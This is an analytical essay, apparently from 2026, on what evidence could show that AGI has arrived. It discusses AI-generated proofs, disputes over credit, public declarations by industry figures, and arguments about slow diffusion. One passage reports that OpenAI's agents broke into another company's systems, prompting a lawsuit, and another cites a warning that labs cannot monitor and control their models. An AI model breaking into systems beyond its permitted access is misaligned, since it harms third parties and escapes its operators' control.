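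DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), a Chinese report on the announcement, says that an internal OpenAI model produced the result and that the company recruited outside experts to check and explain it. The proof came with a Lean version. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, so people could follow the argument as well as check it. Anthropic published its own refutation and said an internal Claude model had found the main algorithm without human input.

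OpenAI announced a result in physics at the same time. Physicists have used Yang–Mills theory since the 1950s to describe the forces between particles, but nobody had proved that its equations define a consistent mathematical object in four dimensions. OpenAI's model proved this for the pure version of the theory, which covers the carriers of the strong nuclear force. The proof solves half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The other half, still open in late November, is to prove that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero.

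A committee of five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, examined OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that a computer could settle whether the formal proof was valid, but not whether it proved what OpenAI had announced. The theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that the construction was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the construction passed them.

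### Why a proof is good evidence

Rice's theorem rules out a perfect certifier for AGI, but a fairly simple program can check whether a formal proof is valid. *The Mathematician at the Wall* contrasts checking proofs with finding them. In a sufficiently rich mathematical theory, no procedure can determine for every statement whether it has a proof. Checking a proof doesn't depend on who or what wrote it, so a mathematician can accept one from a system whose inner workings nobody understands.

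On the same day as Alpöge's Riemann proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that one expert had been reading Masullo's draft for months, and that readers using AI models pointed out problems within about eight hours of the announcement. Alpöge's proof was far longer, yet volunteers verified it in a day because it was in a form that machines could check.

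Proofs in ordinary language do not have this advantage. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that found significant mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints without using a formal proof checker. A mistake in a written argument doesn't make the theorem false, and a separate Lean proof may still be sound, but readers have to know which proof the computer checked. Torres cites work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, did not match the written proof published with it.

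Proofs of famous open problems are especially convincing evidence because generations of mathematicians had tried to find them, so the problems were clearly hard.

### From mathematics to general intelligence

We would expect a person who proved the Riemann hypothesis to be able to follow instructions, notice a missing file and plan a train journey. These abilities usually go together in people, but not necessarily in machines. According to figures collected by AGI Society, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, a benchmark of practical automation tasks.

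The gap between these scores depends on how hard each test is, so it doesn't measure how uneven Astra's abilities are. A harder mathematics test would have lowered the first score, and AutomationBench may include tasks that many office workers would fail. To compare the scores, we would need to know how people do on both tests. Epoch AI's trial on its own staff's work is better evidence because it had a human standard. Astra did not meet that standard, even on tasks much less demanding than research mathematics.

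One possible reason for this unevenness is that mathematical proofs are easy to check. A developer can have a model attempt a million proofs, check each one with a program, and train the model to produce more like those that passed. No program can check a million wedding plans this way, because finding out whether a plan is good takes months and an actual wedding. Easy checking lets us trust a machine's proofs, but it also makes mathematics unrepresentative of intellectual work in general.

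The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky draws a more alarming conclusion from the same property: the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including developing better AI (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, takes this possibility seriously but suggests that AI could instead solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast.

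Both could be right. Many valuable tasks, such as writing software or designing a circuit, can be tested quickly and reliably, but many others, such as managing a team, choosing a research topic or advising a friend, cannot. A system that excelled only at the testable tasks would transform some industries without being AGI. The disagreement is about whether skills learned on testable problems carry over to the rest. More theorems will not settle it, because the evidence would have to come from work that nobody can check automatically.

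The 2026 results are still better evidence of generality than AlphaFold was, because GPT-6 Astra and the public versions of Claude can also write letters, program computers and discuss law. A proof shows a system's great depth in one field. It adds to the evidence of breadth from other tasks but doesn't replace it.

#### Choosing the problems afterwards

We can learn little from announced discoveries about how often a system succeeds, because companies rarely publish their failures. A company might announce that its system solved 400 open problems without saying how many it tried. The success rate would be 80% if it tried 500, which would be remarkable for open problems, but only 1% if it tried 40,000.

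*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tests language models on conjectures randomly sampled from research papers. A proof of a weaker or different statement counts as invalid under the paper's review instructions. This kind of test shows how well a model does on ordinary research questions, including the ones it fails to answer.

Yudkowsky argues that selection cannot explain the Riemann proof, because people had named that problem in advance as a warning sign. This is a strong reply to the view that AI has only solved famous problems that happen to suit it. Experts had also expected the problem to last longer. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof, and that superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. However, Yudkowsky's argument covers only one problem,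 and solving it does not show how often AI would succeed on the others.

### Which system made the discovery?

A claim of AGI is about a particular system, but people often credit discoveries to "AI" in general. When OpenAI's president suggested in September 2026 that Astra might be AGI, the company's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem seemed to support him. AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model had found the proof, while Astra helped to formalise and verify it. Alpöge also used an internal model in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, according to Tao (2026). Outsiders can check what these models proved, but cannot test them on ordinary tasks such as processing an invoice.

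How much people contributed to a discovery also matters. By Alpöge's account, he spent months on the problem with Claude, brought together two ideas from a simpler setting and guided the model to the right analogy. Claude then went far beyond him, using areas of mathematics in which he was not an expert. Torres summarises Quanta Magazine's comparison of this collaboration with the results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. OpenAI's theorems are less famous but better evidence that a machine can do research without expert help.

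Anthropic could measure Alpöge's contribution by pairing the same model with someone who is not a number theorist. The model would get the same computing budget and the notes from before Alpöge's main suggestions, and it would have to be a version that had never seen the finished proof. If it still found a proof, he was not essential.

Earlier mathematicians also contributed. Douglas and colleagues found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which its Yang–Mills construction rests. This is unfair to the people who did that work, and it distorts the evidence about AI. If the main ideas were already in the literature, the machine found, combined and completed them, which takes great skill but is different from inventing a new approach. A reader who doesn't know about the earlier work cannot tell which the machine did.

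De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, describe how a dispute over how much credit people and machines each deserved had already begun in September, after the Navier–Stokes announcement. One of the mathematicians involved compared the episode to the chess champion Garry Kasparov's defeat by the computer Deep Blue. The comparison is imperfect because Kasparov and Deep Blue were opponents, and everybody could see who had made each move.

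Researchers can make it much clearer which parts of a result to credit to AI. *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026) includes a statement listing the seven lemmas and propositions that its authors used GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to prove. The statement credits people with the main ideas and lists the dates by which they had those ideas and the conferences where they presented them. If such statements became standard, observers could track AI's contribution to mathematics as it moved from routine lemmas to central ideas.

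Machines had not yet met Kitano's standard by late 2026. They produced major results, in some cases with little help, but people had usually chosen the problems. There were small exceptions. Anthropic describes an earlier attempt by Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which failed but led to a different new result. Claude then offered to write a paper about that result and recommended that a human number theorist check the work.

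It is too early to judge whether the Riemann proof meets Hassabis's demand for new ideas. Tao had said in March that a solution would probably need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. His first impression in November was that Alpöge's proof made full use of modern work in two advanced fields, the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide to the argument, which still depends on thirteen statements that the guide does not prove. Experts have managed to understand an AI proof of a weaker result, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Nobody can say how original the proof of the full hypothesis is until experts understand it too, although a computer can confirm that it is correct.

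### More papers or more knowledge?

Counting results is a poor way to test for Kitano's continuous flow of discoveries. Reports disagree even on how many results OpenAI released in October, with Quanta giving 377 and Williams 706. The total number of papers is a worse guide, because AI can raise it by making papers easier to write, even if it discovers nothing. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. Its moderators complained of "thin papers of narrow scope", and from 1 October it limited each person to two submissions a month. Times Higher Education reported that submissions still rose to 42,152 in October.

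A correct and important proof can also add less knowledge than it used to. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, describes a common view among mathematicians that proofs were always a proxy for human understanding, and become a worse one when machines can produce them without that understanding. In a September post, Tao (2026) warned that an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem might spoil it as a source of further advances. The answer had little direct use in predicting the weather, for example, so much of the benefit would have come from the methods people developed while looking for a solution.

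Laboratory sciences have a different difficulty, because results must be checked by experiment, which is slow. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins, with specialised biology models helping to supply sequences and select candidates. About 11% of the designs bound to their targets in laboratory tests, according to UA.News. No proof checker could have identified those designs in advance, so somebody had to make the proteins and test them. Binding to a target is also only an early step towards a medicine.

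Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that producing new findings is not what limits science. If they are right, even many AI discoveries might change little, because scientists would still have to test them, understand them and put them to use. The 2026 evidence partly supports them. Mathematicians had 17 million lines of proof to understand, and preprint moderators had more papers than they could easily handle.

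The opposite view is that a shortage of ideas holds progress back. *PASTA and Progress* suggests that automated research could overcome both population decline and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Better ideas can also save laboratory time by reducing the number of tests needed, even if each test takes just as long. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, a laboratory needs to test 299 protein designs if each has a 1% chance of binding, but only 26 if each has an 11% chance.

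In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky acknowledges a weakness in his own argument and asks what would happen if AI could automate only 99% of what scientific and technological progress requires. If the remaining 1% also took 1% of the time, research could still go up to 100 times as fast. But some tasks take much longer than others. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, six of them in clinical trials. If AI did everything else instantly, the drug would still take six years, so development would be only about 1.7 times as fast.

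That calculation is for one drug. If AI could supply a hundred good candidates at once, a hundred trials could run side by side, and after six years there might be many new drugs instead of one. The number of patients and hospitals available for trials would then limit progress, and a count of approved drugs would reflect that limit as much as the AI's ability.

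## Would changes in how people speak, live and govern show it?

In the paper that introduced the imitation game, Turing (1950) made two predictions for about the year 2000. He expected that, after five minutes of questions, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the computer from the person. Although he had set aside the question "Can machines think?", he also expected the use of words and educated opinion to change so much that people could "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted".

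Turing meant this as a forecast. It can also serve as a social criterion, under which machines count as thinking once nobody bothers to dispute it, and nobody has to define thinking or examine a machine. But the word can change its meaning while machines stay the same. In the 1990s, people already said that a chess program was "thinking" when it took a long time over a move, and they meant very little by it. AI companies now display the word "Thinking" while a model works on an answer, so users who say that a model is thinking may just be repeating the label.

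### Has Turing's prediction come true?

In the most relevant survey, *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump*, YouGov asked 1,110 American adults in July 2026 whether AI thinks better or worse than various people.

| Compared with | AI thinks better | AI thinks worse |
|---|---|---|
| The average person | 33% | 29% |
| The average college professor | 30% | 29% |
| Donald Trump | 52% | 19% |
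| Joe Biden | 51% | 17% |
| Neil deGrasse Tyson, astrophysicist | 23% | 27% |

Another 25% rated AI and the average person about the same, so 58% thought AI was at least as good at thinking. That is a remarkable change since 1950, but Americans still disagree. Someone who made this claim to ten randomly chosen Americans would have a 97% chance of meeting at least one who thought AI was worse.

Turing's prediction requires less than this, since a machine can think badly and still be thinking. YouGov did not ask whether AI thinks at all. Respondents who believed it doesn't probably answered "worse" or gave no opinion. Those two groups make up 42% of the sample, so the share who believe AI doesn't think could be anywhere below that.

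Some answers also reflected feelings about people more than beliefs about AI. AI led the average person by only 4 points, but it led Democrats by 13 and Republicans by 15, because supporters of each party rated the other party below AI.

The use of words has changed more clearly. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 29% of respondents named chatbots as the first technology that comes to mind when they think of AI, and only 8% named robots or science fiction. Turing was therefore largely right that usage would change, though his date was decades too early, but so far he has been wrong that contradiction would end. In September 2026, educated people were still loudly contradicting each other over the stronger claim that a machine had general intelligence.

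### The declarations of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday 3 September. At the press briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there" (TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*). He left users to decide whether Astra qualified, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that no contract depended on the term anymore and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this reply as proof that AGI had become a marketing term.

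Brockman had explained his view more fully in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everybody would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He thought Astra, the model before it or the model after it would "cross most people's AGI threshold". This is a social criterion too, since AGI arrives when a system satisfies most people's definitions, whatever those are.

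The ARC Prize Foundation called Astra a major advance but declined to call it AGI, even though the model had just solved the foundation's games almost perfectly in one of two test setups. In April, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* had presented data on how people played the same games and declared, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." The two positions are consistent, since a test can rule a system out without being able to certify it, and ARC Prize had warned when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

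On Saturday Chase Lochmiller, whose company Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, replied on Sunday that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had sold OpenAI the chips and had invested $30 billion in the company that February. That Sunday OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution and arguing that no laboratory could monitor and control its models well enough to keep scaling them up at full speed for much longer.

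Huang had declared AGI before. In March the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when AI would be able to start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion, and Huang answered that AGI had already been achieved (Fortune, 2026). He had in mind an app that becomes hugely popular for a short time, and he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at 0%, as R&D World reports. When he declared AGI again in September, he did not define it.

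Within hours the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accused Huang of offering "no evidence and no definitions" and of trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat" (Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*). Four days later AGI Society found that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, test or threshold. The Next Web thought Brockman was using an OpenAI phrase, systems "generally smarter than humans". That phrase is hardly a test either, and in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), the AI evaluation specialist Rebecca Johnson asks which humans it refers to, at what tasks and with what tools.

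Some of the critics' evidence was weak too. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was sure people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but AGI as defined here has to match people across *most* intellectual tasks, so a few such failures would not rule it out. The economist Basil Halperin, who also denied that AGI had arrived, described supervising an AI for three hours while it moved his playlists from iTunes to Spotify. But he was using GPT-5.6, an older model, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026).

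### Can agreement among speakers be a criterion?

Because definitions of AGI differ, people can agree about what a system does and still disagree about what to call it, so counting opinions on whether AGI has arrived would measure how people use the word. Musser interviewed three researchers with different views. Blaise Agüera y Arcas still dates AGI to the first large language models. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet. Ben Goertzel finds that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark.

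The speakers also influence each other. Huang was replying to Lochmiller, who was celebrating OpenAI's launch, and Huang's post had 10 million views by Monday morning. If a million of those readers then told a pollster that AGI had arrived, they would be repeating one claim rather than judging independently.

Investors have more reason than most people to be careful, because mistakes cost them money. When American markets reopened on Tuesday, shares in Nvidia fell 2%, while those of CoreWeave, a computing company that depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%. Roytburg quotes an analyst who thought investors were responding to OpenAI regaining its lead over competitors, which they could have done without any opinion about AGI.

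Brockman's idea would be more useful if researchers recorded people's thresholds in advance. They could ask 1,000 people to write down what an AI would have to do to convince them that AGI had arrived, then check every year how many of those conditions AI had met. If AI had met 70% of the conditions but only 40% of the panel said AGI had arrived, many panelists would have changed their standards.

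People often stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Musser describes how AI researchers used to redraw the line between people and machines after each advance, including the victories at chess and Go. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, suggests in *OpenAI’s Joshua Achiam* (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026) that society may already have entered an AGI era without fully recognising it, because people got used to abilities that would have amazed them a few years earlier. If he is right, anyone waiting for general agreement that AGI has arrived would wrongly conclude that it has not.

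Some of these revisions are reasonable. Many people once expected that a machine would need something like general intelligence to beat the world chess champion. Then Deep Blue, which could do nothing but play chess, did it by searching millions of positions a second, and people learned that winning at chess doesn't require general intelligence. A revision is more suspicious when the only reason for the new standard is that a machine has met the old one, or when most people would fail the new one.

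Forrester, a consultancy, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts in this way. Marcus helped develop Dan Hendrycks's definition of AGI, which is based on a well-educated adult, but he answered Huang with the ten tasks he and Miles Brundage had proposed. One task is to write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which very few well-educated adults could do. Forrester is right that some of the tasks are too hard for this purpose, but Marcus and Brundage published them at the end of 2024, so they cannot have designed them to exclude Astra.

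### Keeping an agent switched on

What people do with AI may be better evidence than what they say about it, because acting takes time and money. In *Toward a Definition of AGI*, Dan Shipper, chief executive of Every, proposes that AGI has arrived when it makes economic sense to keep an AI agent running continuously. He likes the definition because anyone can observe whether people switch their agents off. An agent worth running continuously would have to find useful things to do without instructions, remember them for weeks, know when to ask for help, and be safe to leave alone. Continuous use would therefore be evidence of several abilities that are hard to test separately.

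A reader, Stefan Wirth, replied that people also leave servers and fridges on. Shipper could answer that a fridge doesn't set itself new goals, but then he would again be judging the agent's abilities, not just whether it was running.

His criterion also depends on price. Suppose an agent watches a shop's inbox and saves the owner $500 a year. Running it for all 8,760 hours of the year makes sense at 5 cents an hour ($438 in total), but not at $1 an hour. By this criterion, AGI could arrive because chips got cheaper, without any change in the software. Conversely, a very capable system may not meet the criterion, because a firm that needs a tax lawyer for three days a year has no reason to run even a brilliant AI lawyer for the other 362.

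Some people were already keeping agents running in early 2026. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived again again* (2026) notes that Huang's earlier declaration cited the popularity of agents such as OpenClaw, which people can leave running on their own computers. At the time, the best agents still failed more than 95% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Some owners may have been saving money and others enjoying a hobby, and the number of installations doesn't distinguish between them. Shipper also calls his threshold irreversible, but one serious security breach could persuade many owners to switch their agents off.

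Mass use is easier to count. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports 1.2 billion weekly users, about one in seven people in the world. Brockman told Stratechery that perhaps a third of Americans use ChatGPT every week. He also admitted that people who use it in place of a search engine may not benefit directly from a more intelligent model. The number of users therefore doesn't reliably show whether the models are improving.

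Emotional attachment is even weaker evidence. A fifth of American adults under 30 say they have had an ongoing friendship with a chatbot, according to YouGov's *One in five American adults under 30*. This is a real change in how people live, but people also confided in ELIZA, a 1966 program that mostly turned their sentences back into questions.

### Political responses

If AGI had arrived, we might expect governments to notice. By late 2026 members of Congress had introduced bills to ban or license advanced AI, and campaigners and a state government had gone to court. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for the world to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*).

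Legislators often ban a technology before anyone has developed it. After scientists cloned Dolly the sheep, dozens of countries banned human cloning, which nobody had done. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar likewise proposed banning superintelligence to prevent it from being built, so their bill is no evidence that it exists.

Two lawsuits from November show the difference between reacting to a warning and reacting to an event. Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five AI developers to stop them from building more advanced models, and cited the companies' own leaders on the danger (Claims Journal, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*). That suit is no stronger evidence of AGI than the leaders' warnings. California sued OpenAI because the company's agents had broken into another company's systems in July. The break-in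 is good evidence that the agents were skilled at hacking, but not that they could do most other intellectual work.

A lack of political response would not show much either. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that the American government's review of Astra was voluntary and that the European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market. Officials therefore did not have to decide whether Brockman was right about AGI.

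Public opinion, which influences politicians, has not closely tracked progress in AI. Gallup (2026) found that 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The share ended almost where it began, although the models improved enormously over those three years.

### Effects produced by belief

The main problem with social criteria is that belief in AGI can change society whether or not the belief is true. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue that AGI is a vague term with a large influence on policy. In their account, promises of AGI helped motivate both Stargate, a huge programme of data centre construction, and a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House of Representatives passed in 2025 and the Senate later removed. The same belief can lead some politicians to restrict AI and others to protect it from restrictions, and neither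 response shows that the belief is correct.

AI companies have an interest in spreading belief in AGI. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes how OpenAI and others took up the term in the 2010s and later made it central to their marketing. Excitement about AGI could therefore come from this marketing as well as from what the systems can do, though the companies' claims may still be true.

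Beliefs can also produce the changes they predict. Suppose school-leavers come to believe that AI will soon do all translation. They stop applying for translation degrees, universities close the courses, and ten years later agencies use AI because they cannot find enough translators. An observer would see a profession disappear, but this could have happened even if machine translation had stopped improving when the belief began to spread, as long as customers accepted the results.

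People's behaviour says more about an AI system's abilities once they have experience using it. A hospital that buys an AI system for the first time may be responding to an advertisement. If it renews the contract at full price after two years of checking the system's work against its own records, it has probably learned that the system is useful. Surveys are harder to interpret. YouGov found that people who use AI a lot are more likely than others to say that it reasons better than humans. Using AI may have convinced them, or people who already admired it may use it more. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving a random half of a group free access for six months and then comparing the two halves' opinions.

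### When the social change is what matters

For many decisions, how society has changed matters more than how intelligent the machines are. Brockman said that 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT. A health ministry needs to know how good the answers are and whether patients act on them before they see a doctor. It would need to know this even if everyone agreed that ChatGPT was not AGI, and it could not learn this from a certificate of general intelligence.

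Some things are also true because people treat them as true. A banknote is money because shops accept it. An "AGI era", the phrase both Brockman and Achiam used, might be like this, although AGI itself is not, since a system's abilities do not depend on what anyone calls it. Historians identify the industrial era by factories, cities and wage labour as well as by what a steam engine could do. Brockman could therefore be wrong about Astra but right about the era, or right about Astra but too early about the era if most people's work and habits have barely changed.

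Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's requirement that a transformative change be practically irreversible suggests a way to measure this. When an AI service fails for a day, observers could record how much work stops and how long it takes to resume. A law firm whose staff go back to drafting contracts by hand that afternoon depends on AI much less than one that no longer employs anyone who can draft a contract, which would find it slow and expensive to go back. The measurement shows dependence rather than intelligence, since a power cut would stop even more work, but a government needs to know about that dependence to plan for the next failure.

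## How much does an observed effect reveal about what a system can do?

Most of the effects that people have proposed as signs of AGI, such as growth, hiring and a law firm's dependence on an AI service, are several steps removed from what the system can do. First a developer has to release the system. Firms then have to adopt it and reorganise their work around it. The new way of working has to raise output, and statisticians have to record the rise. Any of these steps can fail, so a very capable system and a mediocre one can produce the same effect.

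### From ability to statistics

Suppose an AI system can do 80% of what accountants do. The developer blocks it from moving money, so the released version can do only 60%. Firms employing half of the country's accountants buy it. Only firms employing a third of those accountants reorganise enough to hand over everything the released version can do, and the rest hardly use it. AI then does 60% × ½ × ⅓ = 10% of the country's accounting.

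An observer who knows only the final 10% cannot tell this system from a weaker one that can do only 10% of the work but that every firm uses fully. If the observer had also surveyed the firms, they could divide the 10% by one-sixth, the share of accountants at firms that reorganised, and get 60%. They still could not detect the other 20 points, because nobody outside the developer has used them.

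It therefore helps to measure each stage separately. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation to the World Bank, pairs each stage with its own kind of evidence: benchmarks for what a model can do, experiments on whether a product helps its users, surveys of who has adopted it, and economic indicators for the wider adjustment. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* points out that developers improve a system partly by watching people use it, so slow adoption can hold back the system's ability as well as conceal it.

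Even firms that reorganise may not produce more of what people value. If both sides in every lawsuit use AI to file twice as many motions, lawyers write faster, but disputes don't end any sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor describe such arms races in law and scientific research in a September 2025 guide for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology.

The need for people to check a system's work can also limit its effects. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, as summarised in Clark's *Import AI 447* (2026), argues that once machines do most tasks, the benefit to people will depend on how well they can monitor and verify the machines' work. The business professor Ethan Mollick ran into this limit with Claude Fable 5.2. According to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026), AIs acting as critics and fact-checkers found errors in his projects and proposed fixes, but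 he had to judge for himself whether the results were too long, repetitive or dull.

The same ability can have larger effects in some fields than in others. Ben Jones and co-authors estimate, according to EconoTimes, that if AI did all the research work that needs no physical activity, output could rise as much as fifteenfold in computer science and statistics, but only threefold or fourfold in chemistry and biology, where experiments take time. A fourfold rise in biology and a fifteenfold rise in computer science might therefore be evidence of the same AI.

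### Why Narayanan and Kapoor think AGI is visible only in retrospect

Narayanan and Kapoor draw a stronger conclusion from the length of this chain. In their AI Snake Oil essay, they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb's explosion was an unmistakable sign that the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and the bomb changed world politics at once. They expect AGI to have neither a clear sign of success nor such an immediate effect.

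They first object that OpenAI's definition describes the state of the world, not a system, so testing one system against that definition in a laboratory would be a category error. They also argue that a laboratory could not reproduce the mess of real workplaces, so nobody will know whether AI could do the work, even in theory, until it has spread everywhere.

They then argue that this spread takes decades, as it did for electricity, computing and the internet, because people have to invent useful products, learn to use them, redesign organisations and change laws. Technology is not enough without these changes. If steam power alone could cause an industrial revolution, they write, the Roman Empire would have had one. The effects of an AI system are therefore still undecided when it is released. People care about AGI because of its effects, so they can only meaningfully judge in retrospect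 that a system was AGI.

The September 2025 guide goes further and says people might not know that AGI had arrived even afterwards, partly because the concept is so imprecise. A precise threshold would remove some of that doubt. Historians could establish that world growth first passed 10% in, say, 2051. But if the change had taken 25 years, firms would have used dozens of successive systems, and historians could not tell from the date which one was the first AGI.

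The claim about the state of the world is a good objection to *defining* AGI by its effects, but a weaker objection to using effects as *evidence*. A fever is a state of the patient and not a property of a virus, yet doctors rightly treat it as a sign of infection. Because other illnesses cause fevers and some infections don't, they ask how often a fever occurs with the infection and how often without it. The same two questions apply to growth and AGI.

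Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability, which is how well a system solves the tasks it is given, from power, which is how far people allow it to change its surroundings. Effects depend on both. A bank that lets a mediocre system approve loans will see a larger effect than one that lets a superb system only draft letters. This makes capability harder to infer from effects, because an observer must also find out how much power people granted the system.

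### How fast has AI spread?

The retrospective argument depends heavily on diffusion taking decades, and by late 2026 there were four years of evidence since ChatGPT's launch.

Some of the evidence strongly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. They report that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to think. For months, people had had access to much of this ability but had not selected it from the menu. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite surveys in which 11% of American doctors said they asked chatbots for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2023, and 12% in 2024.

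"AI as Normal Technology" warns against confusing deployment, which gives people access to a system, with diffusion, which changes how they work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted only between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. The paper also emphasized that ChatGPT's growth slowed after it reached 100 million users in its first two months, and that it had only about 200 million a year later. That part of the case has weakened, because the slowdown did not last and OpenAI's count of weekly users had reached 1.2 billion by September 2026. But most American firms still made little or no use of AI in the summer of 2026.

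Others read the 2026 evidence the same way. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) quotes an argument from Citadel Securities, a trading firm, that AI may speed up its own development without speeding up its adoption. Lee Vinsel told a conference of historians in November that people were adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable" (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, How to Think About Technology, 2026). Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call advanced AI transformative but expect people and organisations to limit the pace of change more than the technology does (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026).

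*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that a slow transformation can still differ in kind from earlier ones. It also disputes their choice of measures, such as the share of work hours spent using AI. This second objection has some force, because an hour in which a programmer sets twenty agents to work counts the same as an hour spent polishing emails with AI. The share of hours can therefore stay low while the amount of work AI does rises steeply.

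Reorganisation has also been very fast in one industry. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. These firms understand the technology, can test code easily and need nobody's permission to use AI. Hospitals have none of these advantages, and a forecast of decades seems much more plausible for them. If AI companies can use AI to build better AI, they can also increase its abilities enormously before most of the economy has adapted to earlier versions. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this would remove the obstacles outside the laboratory, but they admit that self-improving AI would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong.

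Binder expects dramatic effects eventually. Using data on American industry, he calculates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. But this growth would begin with AI that can do people's cognitive work and would then require robots to multiply, so even on his view AGI would come before its largest effects. The evidence so far supports a delay, but four years of data are too few to tell whether diffusion will take 10 years or 40.

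### Coordination among agents

Besides slow adoption, poor cooperation between AI agents could keep effects small. In *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, an essay for Google's DeepMind Institute, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue that economic change may depend more on how well agents work together than on how skilled each one is. Firms, rather than individuals, do most of the economy's production, and a firm of brilliant agents that cannot cooperate may lose to a firm of ordinary people who work together.

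Their formal paper, *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), illustrates this with a tiny economy of six coders, six writers and two coordinators. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer the reverse. In a firm with m workers, each worker produces:

L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1)

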